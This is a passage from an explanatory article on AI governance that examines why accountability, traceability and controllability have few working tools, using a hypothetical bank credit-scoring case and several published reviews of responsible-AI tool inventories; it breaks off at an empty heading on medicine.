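# Why accountability, traceability and controllability in AI systems have few working tools

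## What accountability, traceability and controllability ask of an AI system

Accountability, traceability and controllability are principles that recur in guidelines for the ethical development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Accountability means that someone must answer for what a system does, and that a person or body is able to judge the answer. Traceability means that people can connect what a system did to who built and ran it, how, and why. Controllability is the degree to which a person or another authorised controller can observe a system's state and change, override or stop its behaviour in time. Developers have plenty of software for testing a model for bias or explaining its predictions, but much less for these three principles. Part of the reason is that much of what the principles require is an arrangement among people and organisations, which no program can supply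 on its own.

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor trains a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. A bank buys the model, retrains it on its own customers' repayment records, sets the score below which it refuses credit, and uses it to score about 2,000 applications a day. Three months after being refused, one applicant writes to ask why, and who will correct the decision if it was wrong. By then the bank has scored about 180,000 more applications, and it may have replaced the model, changed the cut-off or lost the employee who approved either. The fault could lie in the vendor's training data, the bank's retraining, the cut-off or a wrong entry in her credit file. The system may also have worked as intended. *Assembling Accountability*, a report on impact assessments from the research institute Data & Society, calls this problem the "specification dilemma", meaning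 that algorithmic systems can harm people when they fail and also when they work exactly as specified.

### Accountability: an actor and a forum

Writers on AI use "accountability" loosely, as others did before them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, compared the word to a dustbin of good intentions. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of accountability deficits without an agreed way to establish whether one existed. He proposed a narrow definition, which much recent research on AI has adopted.

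Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens's examples of forums include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office, and a forum need not be the actor's employer or client.

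Each element excludes some cases. A bank that describes its credit model on a public web page has not given an account, because it has explained itself to nobody in particular. Nor has a bank that issues a statement and takes no questions. Scholars have argued most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who also required the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility, even if the forum never uses it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be effective at getting wrongs corrected. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, explicitly requires standards, which Bovens's list leaves implicit. Without a lending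 policy or a discrimination law to measure a loan refusal against, a forum would have no ground for accepting or rejecting the bank's explanation.

In the credit case, accountability requires that the bank owe an explanation of this particular refusal to the applicant or to a body that takes up her complaint. That body must be able to ask follow-up questions, and poor answers must be able to lead to consequences, such as an order to reassess her. The applicant can ask the questions herself, but she is a weak forum on her own because she can't impose consequences. An ombudsman, a regulator or a court must be able to impose them for her.

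Identifying the actor is harder. Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, and that making any member answer for all suits only special cases such as a small cabinet. All four strategies assume that the forum is dealing with one organisation, but two organisations shaped the credit model, and each can blame the other. *No One to Blame* (2026) therefore follows a version of Bovens's definition in which several actors, including developers and users, answer to several kinds of forum.

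Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, moral responsibility and liability. Transparency gives a forum information to examine, but information can be public without any forum examining it. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which may depend on what the person knew and controlled, according to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026). An engineer who mislabelled a column of the bank's data may bear responsibility without ever appearing before a forum, while the head of lending may have to account for someone else's mistake. Liability is a legal matter, and its allocation differs between jurisdictions. It supplies one kind of consequence and can do so without an explanation. For example, a bank may pay to settle a claim without ever saying why its model refused the loan.

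### Traceability: from a decision back to its makers

Traceability has a narrower meaning in engineering than in AI governance. As *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) recounts, the international software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. The US standards agency NIST uses the word for the security principle that it must be possible to link an action to the entity on whose behalf it is taken. In AI governance, Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the term to a system's purpose and the decisions behind its design.

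*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, close to the credit case, in which a bank's chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was serving customers, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the deployment and whether anyone had made emergency changes. According to the paper, in many current deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads.

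The credit bank would need two kinds of record, lineage and an event log. Lineage is the recorded history of the data, code, settings and models that went into a system. An event log is a time-ordered record of what the running system received, did and produced, and of what people did to it. The bank could use the log to recover the figures about the applicant that reached the model, her score, the cut-off in force that day and the name of any employee who handled the file. It could use the lineage to find out which past loans the model was trained on and who signed off the retrained version. The vendor holds the earlier part of that lineage, and the bank may see it only if a contract or a law gives it the right.

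### Controllability, and how it differs from human oversight

Controllability concerns what someone can still do about the system. The term comes from control theory. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that controllability in that field depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. Under ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the controller can be a human or "another external agent".

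Controllability means the bank can notice a jump in refusals, reverse a single decision, restore an earlier version of the model, or switch the model off and send applications to staff. Acting quickly matters as much as being able to switch the model off. If the bank catches a faulty update after one day, it has up to 2,000 decisions to review. After three months it has up to 180,000, and many of those applicants will have borrowed elsewhere or given up.

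*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, aimed at reducing risk, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when needed. Oversight depends partly on controllability, since nobody can intervene in a system that offers no means of intervention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A controllable system provides the causal power and, by making its state observable, some of the knowledge, but it cannot make the overseer alert or well-meaning. Data & Society (2026) arrived at a similar list after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that uses AI agents (systems that take actions in pursuit of a task). Its list includes control, knowledge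 of the system, observation and timely intervention.

In the credit case, either of the two can exist without the other. A loan officer who spends five minutes on each application can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need 21 officers to look at all 2,000. Suppose it employs three and gives each an override button. They can then correct any decision, but they will approve most of them unread. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) says that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs does not provide meaningful oversight. It defines an overseer as someone prepared and placed to monitor the process and step in, who does not have to take part in each decision. The bank can also have a good measure of control when no human is watching, for example through a program that suspends the model whenever the refusal rate doubles.

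Researchers do not yet agree on how to use the terms "control" and "oversight". For Manheim and Homewood, control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, while oversight works after the fact or through policy and governance. They would say that an officer who overrides a score before the letter goes out is exercising control, whereas Gaube and colleagues would call the same act oversight. Manheim and Homewood warn that laws and standards that require "human oversight" without settling such questions may build this confusion into their requirements. Using "controllability" for the property of the system and "oversight" for the human activity avoids most of the confusion.

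### Why each principle needs the others and none guarantees them

A forum must establish what happened before it can judge it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality before anyone applies a standard. If the credit bank kept no record of the applicant's inputs or the model version, it can tell the ombudsman how its scoring works in general, but not why it refused her application. The bank also needs records to correct faults. It can restore last quarter's model only if it kept a copy, and it can find other people affected by the same fault only if it logged their applications.

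Who can fairly be blamed for a failure depends partly on who had control. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure when effective control lay elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do so. A loan officer whose screen shows a score and a "confirm" button is in that position. This lack of control excuses the officer but not the bank, because whoever decided to run 2,000 applications a day through a system that staff could not correct had control over that decision, and a forum can fairly question them about it.

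Accountability supports traceability and controllability in return. Bovens observes that actors who expect a forum to judge them adjust their conduct beforehand. A bank that expects questions from a regulator, for example, has a reason to pay for logging and override mechanisms.

Yet an organisation can satisfy one principle and fail the rest. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) found that established methods for writing software requirements make it possible to tell who did an action but do not support one party in calling another to account. A complete event log does not help the applicant if nobody has a duty to open it. An organisation can also have control without accountability, as the bank would if it lowered its cut-off and granted the loan without ever telling anyone what had gone wrong. Bovens argues that accountability is only one form of control, because orders,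 incentives and regulations all direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. He is responding to some political scientists who treat the two as nearly the same thing, and he cites Arthur Lupia, who calls an agent accountable to a principal if the principal can exercise control over it. Bovens's argument concerns control over officials and agencies, and it applies with more force to control over a machine.

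Accountability can also exist without traceability or controllability. A court can summon the bank, hear that it cannot reconstruct the decision, and penalise it for that. The applicant may get compensation, but the bank still cannot stop the model from refusing people like her.

### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to these demands and assigns them by role. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, a provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name; a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The vendor is thus a provider and the bank a deployer, although a bank that puts a retrained model into service under its own name may also be a provider. The Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's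 *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses, which carry strict duties. Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities; the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and says that Brussels bought itself time. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market or in service on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August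 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private bank that installs its model in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged would therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties.

### The development lifecycle and what counts as a tool

The development lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through training, testing and release to operation and retirement. In the credit case, most of these stages happen twice. The vendor plans a product, collects records of past loans, trains and tests a model, and releases it to banks. The bank then makes its own plan, adds its own data, retrains and tests the model, and releases it to its branches, where it operates until the bank retires it. Ojewale and colleagues stress the handoffs between organisations because no single organisation controls the whole lifecycle of a language model. The same is true of the credit model.

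The applicant's letter arrives while the model is in operation or after it has been retired, but whether anyone can answer it depends on earlier stages. During planning, somebody decides what the score should predict and who may suspend the model. During data collection, the vendor makes choices that later stages cannot undo, such as how to treat people whom lenders turned away and who therefore have no repayment history in past loan records. If nobody records which version of the data was used for training, testers and auditors may be unable to recover it. The bank also has to keep the retired model and its logs for as long as refused applicants may complain.

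An implementation tool is something definite that a team can apply at one of these stages to meet a principle: a piece of software, a standard, a template or a defined procedure. Examples are a program that records every score with its inputs and model version, a form on which the vendor states what the model is for, and a written procedure for switching the model off that names the person in charge and that staff rehearse. A sentence in the annual report promising that the bank takes accountability seriously is not a tool, because no team could check whether it had kept that promise. A survey that counted only programs would miss most of accountability, because software can store an explanation and deliver it to a forum, but people acting under rules do the questioning, make the judgement and impose the consequences.

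## Which principles have tools and which do not

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, compared the requirements in ethical AI guidelines with what developers can use to meet them. They concluded that developers lacked tools for accountability, traceability and controllability. Their evidence supports this well for controllability, less well for accountability and hardly at all for traceability.

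Tidjon and Khomh, both at Polytechnique Montréal, inspected more than 350 reports and websites from governments, companies and other organisations. They kept 100 that stated ethical principles or offered ways of putting them into practice. They grouped the principles, which came from 29 countries, under 33 keywords, such as fairness, privacy and controllability. These occurred 521 times, 167 of them in documents from the United States. From the same 100 documents they extracted 121 "implementations": 26 guidelines, 20 laws and regulations, 8 standards, 7 governance documents, 6 checklists, 16 algorithmic assessments, 10 training courses and 28 pieces of software.

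Going by the descriptions in the review, 14 of the 28 programs deal with fairness by measuring or reducing bias. Six help people interpret a model or its data, including SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Two cover several principles, and three protect privacy or security. The remaining three are Deon, which generates ethics checklists for data projects; AI FactSheets 360, which documents models; and Data Version Control, which keeps versions of data and models.

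Tidjon and Khomh named 15 principles that lacked tools: accountability, responsibility, traceability, controllability, equity, justice, contestability, reliability, autonomy, sustainability, governance, integrity, trustworthiness, inclusiveness and transparency. They added a qualification only for transparency, which they thought explanation software partly covered. Accountability was one of 11 principles that they found across most continents, so lack of interest cannot explain its shortage of tools. Controllability was not among the 11.

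### How the finding depends on what counts as a tool

Tidjon and Khomh list traceability as a gap, although they never measured how often guidelines ask for it because it is not one of the 33 keywords. Two of their 28 programs support it. The bank in the credit case could use Data Version Control to recover the exact repayment records it had used to retrain its model. IBM's AI FactSheets 360 collects facts that the bank could show to an ombudsman, such as measurements of the dataset and the actions staff took during deployment. Both programs help with lineage, but none of the 28 descriptions mentions an event log, so the bank would still have needed other software to recover one applicant's score. Tidjon and Khomh cited research on tracing machine-learning models but judged it not yet effective.

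Accountability already had several tools in 2022 if standards, templates and defined procedures count as well as software. The "A" in FAT Forensics, one of the 28 programs, stands for accountability, but the program only evaluates predictive models. The 16 algorithmic assessments include better candidates. Three have "accountability" or "accountable" in their titles, and a fourth is Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, which the review lists by its subtitle. One of the three, from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, sets out a procedure for public agencies that gives the public a period to challenge the assessment.

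Counting all 121 items, however, would overstate the number of tools. The items include laws such as the US Privacy Act of 1974, but a law can require a bank to explain its refusals without giving its engineers a way to do it. The guidelines include academic reviews of other people's guidelines and tools, and Deon is listed twice, once as a checklist and once as software.

Controllability has few, if any, tools under either definition. None of the 28 descriptions mentions overriding, reversing or stopping a system, and none of the checklist or assessment titles refers to human control or oversight. The search may have missed some relevant tools because Tidjon and Khomh collected implementations from documents about AI ethics. An ordinary engineering tool, such as a program for restoring an earlier version of a service, would be counted only if one of those documents mentioned it. The two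 researchers also acknowledge that their two-month manual search may have overlooked items.

### Why other reviews rank the principles differently

Reviews with a different scope found the most tools for other principles. For *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and placed the tools they found in a grid of five principles and seven stages of development. The grid had the most tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing, and very few for deployment. The team left out most of the research on fairness because, they said, a decade of literature would not fit into one row of a table. This is partly why explanation came first in their grid and fairness came first in Tidjon and Khomh's list.

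The grid also has no row for any of the three principles. Morley and colleagues put traceability under "explicability", auditability and redress under justice, and human oversight under autonomy. They doubted that the many explanation tools did much to hold anyone responsible. In their example, a lender that turns down a mortgage because of the applicant's gender could leave gender out and pick an innocuous explanation, such as that a much higher income would have changed the result.

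The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a far larger collection, an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the 938 entries it held on 17 July 2025. Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had few. The researchers do not mention accountability in either group.

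Transparency thus leads the OECD catalogue, although it was on the 2022 list of principles without adequate tools. Developers may well have built more tools since then, but labels explain part of the difference. For transparency, Tidjon and Khomh counted only software that explains models. Papademas and colleagues also count tools that document where data came from, so the catalogue lists some traceability tools under transparency. Papademas's team adopted the OECD's labels without checking each entry, so any errors in the labels carry over into the ranking.

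*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies that describe a working mechanism, such as a tool, a process or a system design, in enough detail for others to assess. (MLOps is the practice of deploying and maintaining machine-learning models.) Nirujan and colleagues found the studies by searching six databases, which returned 2,590 records, and by following citations and checking recent conferences. The studies dealt most often with accountability and auditability, followed by compliance and governance. Human oversight was covered relatively little, and sustainability not at all. Nirujan and colleagues infer that researchers now care more about making systems inspectable and defensible than about improving a model's behaviour in isolation.

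The search terms made that result more likely. Every record had to contain at least one term from a list that included "audit trail", "traceability", "lineage", "logging" and several phrases for monitoring. The list had no term for human oversight, overriding a decision or shutting a system down. The search could therefore have missed a study of how loan officers correct a credit model, unless the study also discussed logging or monitoring.

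The reviewers also disagreed often about which studies to include. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Since they rejected 426 of the 455 full texts from the main search, another pair of reviewers might have chosen a noticeably different set. The gap between accountability and human oversight may be large enough to remain in a different set, but small differences between neighbouring principles mean little.

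### Who uses the tools, and who checks them

Counting tools by principle does not show whether they are ever used to give an account to a forum. In *Putting AI ethics to work*, Ayling and Chapman (2022) instead classified tools by type and by who would use them. They collected 169 documents between May 2019 and December 2020 and kept the 39 that offered something practical: 16 impact assessments, 16 audits and 7 technical or design tools. All the impact assessments relied on a checklist or questionnaire, but only five included a process for participation. Only five of the 39 tools involved an outside party or made results public, and organisations used the rest to assess themselves.

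For accountability, whether an outside body sees a tool's results matters more than the number of tools. If a bank keeps a self-assessment in its own files, no outside body can use it to hold the bank to account. An "audit" is not necessarily independent either, because, as Ayling and Chapman point out, people in the field also use the word for a technical test of bias.

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 tools by the role and development stage each addressed. They searched two databases and five earlier reviews, including those by Morley and colleagues, by Ayling and Chapman, and by Prem (2023), who reviewed tools for developers. Two of them first labelled a small sample independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

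Kuehnert and colleagues also checked whether each tool's creators had offered any evidence that it was usable or effective. Only 82 (36.3 per cent) had, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. The other 144 had offered none (the paper's figure of 151 does not match its total). Of the 82 validated tools, 64 addressed the work of developers and 15 addressed the work of an organisation's leaders. Nine addressed end users, such as the loan officer who reads the score, and eight addressed affected communities, including refused applicants. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools intended for governments and policymakers, so their figures do not show which tools regulators have.

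The six reviews overlap in the tools they cover and differ in what they count, so their totals do not form a trend.

| Review | Year | What it counted | Best served | Poorly served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | 2019 | 425 sources | Explaining outputs during testing | The deployment stage |
| Ayling and Chapman | 2022 | 39 tools from 169 documents | Self-assessment within organisations | Outside verification or publication (5 tools) |
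| Tidjon and Khomh | 2022 | 121 implementations, including 28 pieces of software | Fairness (14 of the 28) | 15 principles, including accountability, traceability and controllability |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | 2025 | 226 tools, 82 of them validated | Developers (64 of the 82) | Affected communities (8 of the 82) |
| Papademas and colleagues | 2026 | 938 catalogue entries | Transparency, fairness, robustness | Explainability, digital security, sustainability |
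| Nirujan and colleagues | 2026 | 44 studies | Accountability and auditability | Human oversight; sustainability absent |

### What each principle lacks today

There are many documents on accountability and a growing amount of software for producing evidence, but few tools give a forum a role, and there is little evaluation. The OECD catalogue includes 24 trust marks, which are schemes that certify a system or organisation against set criteria. According to Papademas and colleagues, these schemes mainly address data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom regulators or other policymakers. Affected people have few validated tools, and many of those apply only once a system is in operation, when it may already have harmed someone. Kuehnert and colleagues found only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, that lets affected communities help decide whether a system is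 worth building.

A tool for outside scrutiny can nevertheless cover the whole lifecycle. Kuehnert's team found only two validated tools that did so, Microsoft's fairness checklist and the accountability framework of the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The framework gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to follow.

Traceability has both software and documents, but the main problem is that they are underused. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues describe a study by Foalem and colleagues (2025) of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers mostly logged training metrics, settings and system performance. Despite using these libraries, they rarely logged fairness measures, privacy settings or results for particular groups of people. The review also covers a study by Zampetti and colleagues (2026)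 of 53,925 open-source repositories, where developers had adopted lightweight programs for tracking experiments far more than tools that reorganise the whole development process. A tracker helps a developer immediately by showing which settings produced the best model, and it also preserves part of the lineage. Records that matter only when somebody complains have no such immediate benefit. Open-source projects may be a poor guide to banks, which have to satisfy regulators, but these findings suggest that having the software available is not enough.

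Traceability mechanisms also lack evaluation. Many of the 44 studies present a design or a prototype, and few follow a mechanism through long use in a working organisation. Nirujan's team adds that existing mechanisms rarely connect lineage with signals from the running system and the decisions people made about it, so an investigator with all these records may still have to match them by hand.

Controllability has more software than the 2022 list suggests, because researchers file much of it under safety, monitoring or governance. GovernAI, one of the tools in the 44 studies, can automatically quarantine or withdraw a model that breaks a rule, such as a fairness threshold. SMIRK, a pedestrian-detection component for emergency braking in cars, has a monitor that looks for images unlike those the system can handle. When it finds one, it can automatically keep the unreliable output from affecting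 the car. Adoption is again a weak point. Zampetti and colleagues found far less use of tools for detecting changes in data or checking a model after release than of experiment trackers.

There are fewer procedures for human control, and there is less evidence on whether they work. Nirujan and colleagues found that many authors acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer explain how to assign responsibility for it, fit it into daily operations or test how well people and systems work together. The 44 studies offer even less on AI agents. Only two mention language models or agents in their titles. One proposes a way to certify applications built on language models, and the other uses agents to find and reduce bias. A bank could find software that withdraws an ordinary credit model when a measurement crosses a limit. It would find much less help deciding which of the day's 2,000 applications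 its three loan officers should examine, or what to do when two officers disagree.

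## Why these principles are hard to turn into engineering requirements

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. One common measure of fairness is the gap between the two approval rates, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. An engineer can compute that gap from a list of applicants and decisions, choose a limit such as 0.05, and write a test that rejects any model whose gap exceeds it. The principle of fairness has then become an engineering requirement, a statement precise enough for a team to build to and check.

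Accountability cannot be calculated this way. A second bank could run the same model on the same 200 applicants and make the same decisions. If the first bank answers to an appeals body that can question its staff and order it to reconsider a refusal, while the second answers to nobody, only the first is accountable. But a formula that uses only the applicants' data and the decisions would give the same result for both banks. No function of a system's inputs and outputs can therefore measure accountability. The same applies to much of traceability and controllability, because the banks could make the same decisions but differ in what records they keep or whether anyone can switch the model off.

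### The limits of measurement

Even fairness can be only partly expressed as a number. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people and approves 60 in the first group and 45 in the second. In both groups, 80 per cent of approved applicants repay, and 40 per cent of refused applicants would have repaid. An approval or a refusal therefore indicates the same chance of repayment in either group. But the groups have different approval rates, and the bank has also turned away 25 per cent of the reliable borrowers in the first group (16 of 64) and 38 per cent in the second (22 of 58).

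The news organisation ProPublica found a disparity of this kind in COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, explains that the disparity followed mathematically from two facts: arrest rates differed by race, and the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more in a bail hearing and defend the choice. Tidjon and Khomh add that fairness software examines data, models and outputs but does not check whether the design process was fair. Even a partial measure gives developers something to build on, which probably helps explain why half of the programs in their review dealt with fairness.

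Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, similarly contrast accountability with performance, which engineers can often express in hard numbers. They report that computer scientists tend to build something and call it accountability without defining the term, but the choice of definition changes what a team has to build. Under Bovens's definition, the forum judges the bank's conduct. Under the political scientist Lindberg's, the forum may punish the bank only for failing to explain itself, however bad its conduct. RACI charts, which managers use to assign roles, allow exactly one accountable person for each decision. A team told to "make the system accountable" could satisfy one of these definitions and fail the others.

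They propose checking a design's structure with structural causal models, which state mathematically which factors in a system determine which others. A developer models the system, expresses the chosen definition of accountability as a pattern of causes, and looks for that pattern in the model. For the bank, Bovens's definition would require a path from each lending decision to the information that the forum receives, and another from the forum's judgement back to the bank. The team can then find out whether either path is missing before the bank refuses anyone a loan.

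This solves part of the measurement problem because it distinguishes the two banks, but it doesn't show whether the appeals body does its job. Counting appeals would help, though the counts are ambiguous. If the body overturns no refusals, the model may be excellent, or the body may be approving every decision without reading it.

### Many hands and long supply chains

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. The first is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses. The others are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", that people blame the computer, and that software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has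 made all four worse.

Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels. No single person in a company makes every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and some parts come from other companies. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Finally, the hardware or its connection to the software can fail. Machine learning adds people who choose the task, select the data, pick the type of model and compare trained versions. Developers also often start from a model that another company has trained, so the same problem recurs in how that model was made.

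When many people contribute to a system, it can also be hard to tell who deserves an explanation. If a credit model makes more mistakes about one group, everyone in the group faces a higher risk of being wrongly refused, but only some of them are. Cooper and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether the bank owes an explanation to the whole group or only to the people it refused.

These difficulties grow when the people involved work for different organisations. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems that several organisations, linked by flows of data, produce and run together. It calls the limit on how far anyone can see along such a supply chain the "accountability horizon". The chain may also cross borders, which lets companies choose to operate where the rules are lightest. According to *Mapping the AI Supply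 Chain* (2026), each participant may take responsibility only for the component it directly controls and overlook harm elsewhere.

Some faults belong to no single component. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may arise from the way technologies interact and may stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. In the credit case, the vendor's model might read a missing income as zero, while the bank's application form lets self-employed people leave the income box empty. Either choice could be harmless alone, but together they would lead the bank to refuse self-employed applicants with good incomes. Each company could still show that its own part worked as designed.

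Several replies to this problem are partly convincing. Cooper and colleagues say that tracing such harms is a technical challenge that can be addressed, and in the example above a competent investigator with both companies' records could find the cause in an afternoon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each participant contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Other lawyers would avoid the search for fault through strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless. A review in the online law journal Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for this approach.

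Tracing and dividing responsibility both require access to the other company's records, which largely depends on contracts and bargaining power. A small bank that buys from a dominant vendor may have to accept whatever access the standard contract allows. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) therefore treats AI supply chains as economic arrangements as well as technical ones, and asks which arrangements enable or block redress. Strict liability requires less information, but it may not produce an explanation.

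### Behaviour that no line of code specifies

In a conventional lending program, an engineer might write a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. If the rule is wrong, someone can find the line, see who wrote it and change it. A trained model has no such line, because each refusal results from many numerical settings acting together. A training procedure adjusts these settings, often thousands or millions of them, until the model's predictions fit past loans well enough. Staff who want to stop one kind of refusal usually have to retrain the model, which may change other decisions too. Tidjon and Khomh add that some models keep learning from new data while in use, so a check made before release can go out of date.

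Errors are also harder to blame on anyone. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can describe every misdiagnosis as expected. A bank that made 2,000 decisions a day at the same accuracy would get about 120 of them wrong. A refused applicant could not show from her own case that anyone had been careless, because hers might be one of the 120 expected errors. Cooper and colleagues argue that calling an error an unavoidable bug was often a ploy in 1996, but that the claim is more plausible for machine learning, which is statistical.

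A forum can respond by examining the total number of errors. If errors occur independently, chance would keep the count between about 100 and 140 on most days, so a count of 200 would need another explanation, such as a faulty update or a change in who was applying. The forum can also ask who decided that 94 per cent was good enough for lending, and why. This method is difficult to apply to lending because the bank discovers a bad loan only months later, and it can't learn whether applicants the model would refuse would have repaid unless it lends to some of them.

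When nobody can find a faulty line of code or a careless act, people may be tempted to blame the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helped to cause the death but had no intentions. Cooper and colleagues likewise object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it directs attention away from the people who developed, own and operate the system.

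### Who pays, and what records may cost

Some obstacles would remain even if a team knew exactly what to build. The bank pays for storing logs, staffing an appeals desk and rehearsing a shutdown, while much of the benefit goes to refused applicants and to whoever investigates their complaints. Competitors that skip the work have lower costs.

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, asked practitioners about such pressures. They collected 54 survey responses through social media and mailing lists, and interviewed six people in the UK who worked in start-ups, large technology companies and the public sector. Ninety-one per cent of the survey respondents thought it very important to design AI products ethically. Seventeen of the 54 said doing so brought extra costs. Most of the 17 also thought it improved consumer trust, but both interviewees and survey respondents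 said the expense was hard to justify without a clear return. Data protection was an exception, because companies had to pay for it.

Responsibility inside companies was also unclear. 24 per cent of respondents said everyone involved should ensure ethical design, and only 13 per cent thought the executive team should share the responsibility. Interviewees warned that individuals who feel responsible but lack support from senior managers risk retaliation and burnout. Only 6 per cent of respondents had used an external audit. One interviewee said that people wanted to do the right thing but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Several wanted enforceable standards, provided they were specific enough to act on.

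The sample was small and self-selected, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are unreliable as estimates for the industry. If anything, this bias strengthens the finding about cost, since even sympathetic practitioners had trouble getting the money. The study also predates the EU AI Act. A law that binds every competitor can remove the disadvantage of paying first, as data protection law did, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

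Records carry a further risk for the company that keeps them. A log that lets an ombudsman reconstruct one refusal may also help the applicant's lawyer prove discrimination and find others with the same complaint. A bank with poor records might find it easier to deny fault. Few companies would admit to keeping thin records for this reason, so it is hard to establish how often they do. A forum can reduce the incentive to keep poor records by penalising the failure to give an account, which is the only ground for sanctions that Lindberg's definition recognises. The bank gains nothing from poor records if an unexplained refusal costs it at least as much as a wrongful one.

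Privacy is a better reason than fear of litigation to log less. The logs hold incomes, debts and addresses, which thieves or inquisitive employees could misuse for as long as the bank keeps them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. Handling complaints can be such a purpose, but would not justify keeping everything for ever. Kacianka and Pretschner's causal models could ease the conflict between privacy and accountability by helping a team work out which facts a forum needs and which the log can omit.

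Trade secrecy mainly affects what one company will show another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* names commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers and never reaches the user. Kroll's work suggests that the conflict is narrower than vendors may claim. He argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system, and that reviewers should ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and how they tested the result. A vendor could give much of this information to a regulator in confidence, but the refused applicant would still have to rely on the regulator's account.

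### What medicine has and AI development lacks

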